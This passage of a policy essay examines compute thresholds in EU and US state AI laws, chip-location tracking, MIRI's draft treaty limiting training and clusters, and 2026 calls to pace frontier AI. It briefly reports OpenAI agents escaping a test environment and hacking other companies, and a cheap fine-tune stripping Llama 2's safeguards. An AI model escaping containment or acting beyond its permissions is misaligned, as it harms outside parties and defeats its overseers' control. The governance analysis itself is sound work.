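| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 1.0–2.1 × 10^25 before post-training | Probably above | Below |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | 3.3–5.5 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
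| Start-up without revenue, 100,000 H100s for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | Above | Basic duties |
| Meta or SpaceXAI, the same run | 3.1 × 10^26 | Above | Full duties |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute comes within 3% of the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Under the Act's recitals, the total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. DeepSeek did a lot of post-training, so its total is very likely above the threshold.

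Reflection's Beam is harder to place. Its pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, but its reinforcement learning used more than twice as many GPU-hours. If a GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and utilisation during reinforcement learning was between 5% and 20%, the total is

3.3 × 10^24 + 7.1 million × 3,600 × 2.5 × 989 trillion × (0.05 to 0.2) ≈ 0.7 to 1.6 × 10^25

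So an outsider can't tell whether Beam crosses the EU threshold, even with Reflection's detailed report. Reflection can presumably work it out from its own records, but regulators have to rely on the developer's figure or get access to those records.

The newer American laws may not cover governments that train their own models. New York and Illinois apply their duties to a "person", and their definitions of the term end with "any other nongovernmental organization". A government research centre such as the Technology Innovation Institute may fall outside that definition. A state-owned company such as Humain is still a corporation, and would probably count as large because its owner, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, controls other companies with high revenue.

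### How a rich newcomer can count as small

Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion, as Reflection and Thinking Machines did, and uses it to develop a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP. The final training run costs about $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour. If that run takes 10–23% of the start-up's research compute, as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the whole programme costs $0.6–1.4 billion. The start-up can pay for all of it with investors' money, which isn't revenue, before it has any customers.

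The start-up would have only the basic duties and wouldn't have to write a safety framework or publish risk assessments. The penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large developers, so neither state's attorney general could fine the start-up under those clauses, even for failing to report an incident. In California, an employee who suffered retaliation could still sue. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a company that first earned more than $500 million in 2027 wouldn't become a large developer until 2028.

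If a newcomer has an established owner, the owner's revenue counts too and can put the newcomer over the limit. The AI segment of SpaceX, which includes X, had $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025, so SpaceXAI is well over the limit even though most of that money probably didn't come from Grok. A minority investor's revenue doesn't count unless the investor controls the company, so Nvidia could put a billion dollars into a newcomer without control and not make it "large".

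California's legislators write in the law's findings that they want to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which explains the exemption. Revenue is also easy to check from a company's accounts, and companies with more revenue tend to have more users who could suffer if something goes wrong. But a model's ability to help with a weapon doesn't depend on its developer's sales. The legislators acknowledge in the same findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

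New York's early drafts came closer to solving this problem. One version on the State Senate's website defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total on training such models. The imaginary start-up would have met this definition with its first model.

A fixed spending condition would eventually exempt runs that the compute threshold was meant to catch, though, because computing tends to get cheaper. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s, so it costs less than $100 million once the rental price falls below $1.43 an hour. Rental prices rose in 2026, but the cost of a FLOP has fallen steadily over the longer run.

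### Does training compute predict danger?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), discuss two objections from the AI researcher Sara Hooker. She questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which Koessler co-wrote, accepts part of the first objection, because a model's capabilities are already an imperfect guide to the harm it might do, and compute is only a rough guide to capabilities.

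The clearest problem with compute thresholds is that they miss small specialised models. The protein model AlphaFold 2 took less than 10^23 operations to train. A biological model trained with that much compute could be dangerous, yet it would be a thousand times below the American threshold. The 2023 order dealt with this by setting a separate limit for biological models, but the state laws cover only general-purpose models.

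Changes made after training can also matter a lot even when they use little compute. In one experiment that Sastry and colleagues describe, researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. The state laws count compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but $200 worth adds almost nothing to a total of 10^26 operations. To count as a frontier developer in California, a company must also have used, or plan to use, the threshold amount itself. A latecomer that modifies another company's enormous open-weight model with little compute therefore seems to fall outside the law.

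Better methods weaken the link further. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is a low estimate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP needs only about 10^25 FLOP after two years. If it falls tenfold a year, the same drop takes one year.

Distillation lets a follower benefit from compute that is counted in another developer's total. The early New York draft defined "knowledge distillation", but the final act doesn't mention it. The EU handles this somewhat better because it counts the compute used to generate artificial training data. But generating a teacher model's answers takes a tiny amount of compute compared with training the teacher.

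Reinforcement learning causes less trouble for the legal definition, because all three states count it explicitly. But its compute is hard to measure, as with Beam, and a FLOP of reinforcement learning may improve a particular skill much more than a FLOP of pre-training. Two models with the same total could therefore have very different abilities.

None of the thresholds counts inference. A model that spends longer thinking about a problem can give a better answer, so some of its capability comes from computation after training. Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Flash took only about a quarter of the compute set by the EU threshold, but the model matches GPT-5.2 on DeepSeek's reasoning tests when given that extra time. A company with a big cluster can also run thousands of copies of a model at once. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold based on owning computing infrastructure, which would help here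 because the same infrastructure can both train and run models. The cluster-reporting rule in Biden's order was a threshold of this kind.

### A filter, and what might replace it

Heim and Koessler reply that regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer review, then decide what the developer has to do based on that review. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* takes the same view and warns against using compute alone to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

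This is a good answer to the complaint that many large models are harmless, because their developers only have to do some paperwork and testing, which costs little compared with a $140 million training run. Developers can also calculate compute before training starts, which gives them time to prepare. But the filter misses dangerous models below the threshold, so nobody examines them closely. Efficiency gains and distillation make such misses more common each year.

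Only a handful of models exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP now, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. At least as many would exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. The forecast depends on developers continuing to get more compute, which the supply of chips and electricity may not allow. If the forecast is roughly right, most models above the American threshold in 2030 will come from developers that aren't leading.

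A government that wants its compute threshold to follow the frontier should raise it as training runs grow, but one that wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should lower it as training becomes more efficient. California has asked its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the state's definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that the definition keeps applying to models at the frontier. That points towards a higher threshold, which would exempt more latecomers, including some whose models have the abilities that worried legislators in 2025.

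Capability tests are a more direct measure than compute of the dangers people fear. A regulator could require extra precautions for any model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, however much compute was used to train it. But a model can't be tested until it is built, and a poor test may miss an ability that users later find. Testing every small model would also be expensive. The state laws already combine the two approaches. They use compute to determine which developers are covered, then require the large ones to set capability thresholds. The weakness is that developers choose these thresholds themselves, although Illinois will have auditors check that they follow their own rules.

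Another option is to regulate whole companies according to what they spend on AI research and development. This would include experiments, which use most of the research compute but don't count towards the thresholds. It would also cover a well-funded start-up before it had revenue, and a developer that kept its best model for internal use. Regulators would need to separate spending on frontier research from everything else, which would be hard at a company like Meta, which uses the same chips to choose advertisements. The rule would still not cover a small team that distilled a dangerous model on a few dozen GPUs.

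For a latecomer buying 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, a combination of tests would probably work better than any single test. A rule could apply the full duties to any developer that passes a compute threshold and either has $500 million in revenue or has spent a similar amount on AI compute. This would catch the start-up with $2 billion from investors but not most university groups. A separate, much lower threshold for biological models, like the one in the 2023 order, would cover one of the most worrying cases that a general threshold misses.

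## Could governments monitor or limit large clusters?

Governments can find the largest clusters fairly easily because 100,000 H100s use about as much electricity as 115,000 American homes. Small clusters are much harder to find, and the strictest proposal would require states to locate every set of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The table lists the main proposals from mildest to strictest.

| Proposal | Who reports to whom | Effect on a new buyer |
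|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Cloud companies report high-risk customers to their government | Renters must identify themselves, owners needn't |
| Cluster register | Owners report their chips to their government | Some paperwork |
| Location checks on exported chips | Chip makers report suspected smuggling to the US Commerce Department | Foreign buyers accept inspections or tracking |
| International limit on training | States declare clusters, and developers' planned runs, to an international body | Can own chips, but can't train a competitive model |

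### Checks on customers and lists of clusters

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to find out who their customers are and report suspicious ones, as banks must. The requirement would apply only above a certain amount of compute, which the government would adjust over time to cover frontier development while exempting most customers. They also want other countries to adopt similar rules. Without those rules, customers could avoid the checks by renting abroad.

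Such a scheme would barely affect a developer like Reflection, which rents from SpaceX and Nebius. It wouldn't have covered xAI when it built Colossus, because xAI bought its own chips. A customer that rents from several companies may appear to use less compute than it does, unless the companies or the government combine their records.

A register of clusters would also cover owners. President Biden's 2023 order included such a rule, but a cluster of 10,000 H100s would have fallen far below its reporting threshold. A register meant to cover latecomers would need a much lower threshold and more officials to read the reports.

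### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, would apply to advanced AI chips exported from the United States. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for these chips within a year of the bill becoming law, so that someone can check whether they have ended up in China or another restricted country (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

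Under the US Chip Security Act, the mechanism for checking on chips could be software, hardware or an inspector who visits the site and counts them. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 0, and that the bill doesn't force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch. The Commerce Department could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness. Chip makers would have to pass on credible information about smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

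The most demanding option is a location signal, or ping, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. That is precise enough to distinguish a chip in Abu Dhabi from one in Shanghai.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a Newsroom America article relaying an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that he has nothing in writing and that Nvidia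 didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account became more believable on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for American government audits.

The bill is not yet law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that all the congressional leaders whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

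Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, points out that the text specifies "periodic" inspections rather than unannounced ones, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. A separate bill would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information. It has passed the Senate, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

The Chip Security Act would affect G42 in Abu Dhabi or a data centre in Malaysia, but not a company that buys American chips and keeps them in Tennessee. It also deals only with where chips are, so a buyer that passes every location check could use them to train whatever it likes.

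### A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP

Limits on training itself would need many countries to agree. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team give much more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe, which they think could take decades.

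| What the draft limits | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Above 10^22 FLOP | The developer needs approval before it starts |
| Post-training runs | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training runs | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Clusters | Above 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared, monitored site |

A buyer running 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need approval for any run longer than 42 minutes, and in less than three days the run would be large enough to be banned. Even MiniMax-M2, which took less compute than the other 2026 open-weight models compared earlier, would be illegal to train.

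Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their ban limits training compute instead. They set the threshold a little below the compute used for strong models in 2025, partly to allow for better algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by the middle of that year. Developers had published many of them, so no government could recall them. The separate limit on post-training is meant to prevent large changes to those older models.

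The limit of 16 H100-equivalents follows from the training limits. If 16 H100s work with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, which is optimistic, their combined speed is

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with an undeclared set of that size could therefore cross the lower threshold, but a banned run would take too long to be practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

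But it would affect nearly every company that develops or serves large models. One of Nvidia's cabinets of 72 GB200s counts as about 180 H100-equivalents. The draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips. Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes for its parameters alone, so even a company that only wanted to run K3 from its chips' memory would have to do so in a monitored site.

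### How would inspectors check?

Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared sites and hand over a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay in the register until they were destroyed under supervision. Owners could keep their data centres, but those with small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

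A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

Inspectors would then need to check that chips declared for serving users weren't training a new model. The draft suggests using cameras, measuring power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning some declared jobs to see whether the results match. Slow cables between chips could also help. Training needs much more communication between chips than serving a model does, so a company could keep serving an existing model but would find it hard to train a new one. If inspectors couldn't verify what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

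Governments already supervise other industries this closely. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, and each commercial nuclear plant in the United States has two resident government inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that these precedents show that monitoring is possible, but not that it would work for AI. Chips that inspectors could securely monitor remotely might take another two to five years to develop, so the draft starts with inspectors on site.

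The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which other countries could join later. An international technical body would propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the training or cluster limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

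### What happens to a fixed limit?

Although a veto usually protects existing rules, here it could weaken them, because better algorithms let developers achieve more each year within a fixed compute limit. At a cautious estimate of a threefold efficiency gain per year, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now will achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is more than the highest estimate for Kimi K3's pre-training.

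To keep the same capabilities out of reach, the council would have to lower the ban's threshold to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP over those three years, or to 10^21 FLOP at a tenfold rate. The cluster limit would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to 0.6 of one at the slower rate. Scher and colleagues conclude that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't want governments to monitor those.

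They therefore want to ban research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips, with exceptions for specific uses such as medicine. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would monitor those people through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. This seems to me the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can have a good idea anywhere and test it at a small scale, which is harder for inspectors to detect than a large number of chips.

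### How much can outsiders see?

Private researchers have used satellite images to estimate the size of the site where OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5, and environmental lawyers have counted Colossus's gas turbines from the air. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Scher and colleagues think clusters of about 10,000 H100s could be found, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. Sixteen H100s and their supporting computing equipment draw about 23 kilowatts, roughly as much as one 22-kilowatt car charger.

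Images and power use mostly reveal how large a cluster is. A site serving millions of users can look much like one training a new model, so a government also needs access to the site or its records to tell the two apart.

Sales records can help find smaller clusters because few companies make the chips, but chips change hands after the first sale. Outside researchers can't fully account for roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, and the high end of their estimate for chip smuggling into China is more than five times the low end. Governments could demand records that researchers can't see, which would narrow these gaps unless a government wanted to hide its own clusters.

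Scher and colleagues are right that the absolute number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. Chip makers had sold around 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Even if inspectors found 99.9% of them, the missing 20,000 could do a banned training run in about a day and a half if someone gathered them in one place. Gathering them is unlikely, and a cluster of that size would be easier to find than its parts.

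The stock of chips is also growing quickly. Companies and governments are spending almost $1 trillion on data centres worldwide in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Each year that governments delay, inspectors have more chips to find and more investors have a reason to oppose limits.

### What do the 2026 calls to slow down ask for?

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. A week later, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, was that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter soon had 1,224 signatures, and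 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

The letter mainly asks for tools and gives no figure for training compute or cluster size. It doesn't call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and apply the same rules to every company at once (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might accept a slower pace if the others did but loses ground if it slows down alone. Chip monitoring is one of the few ways to check that rivals are keeping a promise to slow down.

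In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He also wants to restrict the chips and chip-making equipment that reach China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

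*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with speed limits on using AI to improve AI. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). His company, Anthropic, has promised to wait 14 days and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also supports the Chip Security Act and two other bills aimed at China.

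A waiting period doesn't stop anyone from buying GPUs. Anthropic's promise also covers only models that advance the frontier, so a law with the same condition would exempt a latecomer until it caught up.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is far too short. He had compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but after the second essay he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

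*Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, raises the opposite worry, that fear of self-improving AI will lead to harmful policy. It discusses METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute had grown even faster. If compute explains most of the improvement, a limit on chips would slow the company more than a two-week wait would.

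### How have governments responded?

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's first essay an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Neither reaction suggests the United States and China are close to running a joint inspection body.

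Governments have taken smaller steps. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents and says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends measures similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes. The US government has also intervened directly in model releases. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls.

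Congress and the Commerce Department have concentrated on China. Besides the Chip Security Act, the defence bill is due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The department's November rule on renting already limits some of that access. The Match Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment. These measures could stop a Chinese latecomer from assembling a large cluster but wouldn't limit an American latecomer.

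### Who would gain from limits?

Limits on large clusters could keep newcomers from adding to a race. When a rival gets close, the leader has more reason to cut corners on safety. A rule that stopped a future latecomer like xAI from training a frontier model might let the leaders be more careful, or it might only make them richer.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was winning, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Karpf agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. Even if Amodei's proposal is sincere, it can still protect his company's position.

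MIRI's draft agreement would hurt the leading developers more than Amodei's proposals would, because it would also stop them from training larger models. But OpenAI could probably keep selling access to models it had already trained with hundreds of times as much compute as the new limit allows, and no newcomer could legally train a model to match them. Someone who had just bought 10,000 GPUs would mostly be limited to running older models or renting the GPUs out for that purpose. The ranking of developers when the agreement was signed might last for decades.

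The same dispute exists between countries. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their advantage in compute with export controls. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries, according to The Decoder. The Toda Peace Institute objects that Amodei often compares AI to nuclear weapons but omits the nuclear age's main institutional lesson when he discusses international rules. His coalition would start with trusted partners and treat universal membership as a distant hope. A country outside it would have little reason to accept inspections.

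Governments could instead spread access, for example by expanding the public computing programmes that Europe and India already run. Universities could then test the leaders' claims, and small companies could build products the leaders neglect. Spreading access would also make it less likely that a few people end up controlling the most powerful systems. Scher and colleagues expect that a private company would build superintelligence if nothing changes, leaving control with perhaps one to ten people. They admit that authoritarian governments could misuse the monitoring in their own plan, but think the current path is worse.

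Spreading access makes AI development harder to supervise, because each additional capable developer needs inspectors, can leak its models, and has to agree to any slowdown. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer might need a couple of years. Public programmes that trained strong new teams elsewhere would shorten the catch-up time during a joint pause.

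A government that hands out chips loses track of them much as a private seller does. If it instead offers hours on a shared machine, the operator knows who is using it and can refuse very large jobs. Many useful experiments need less than 10^22 FLOP, the point at which even MIRI's draft would begin to require approval. A public programme limited to such experiments would help researchers study AI without giving OpenAI a new competitor.
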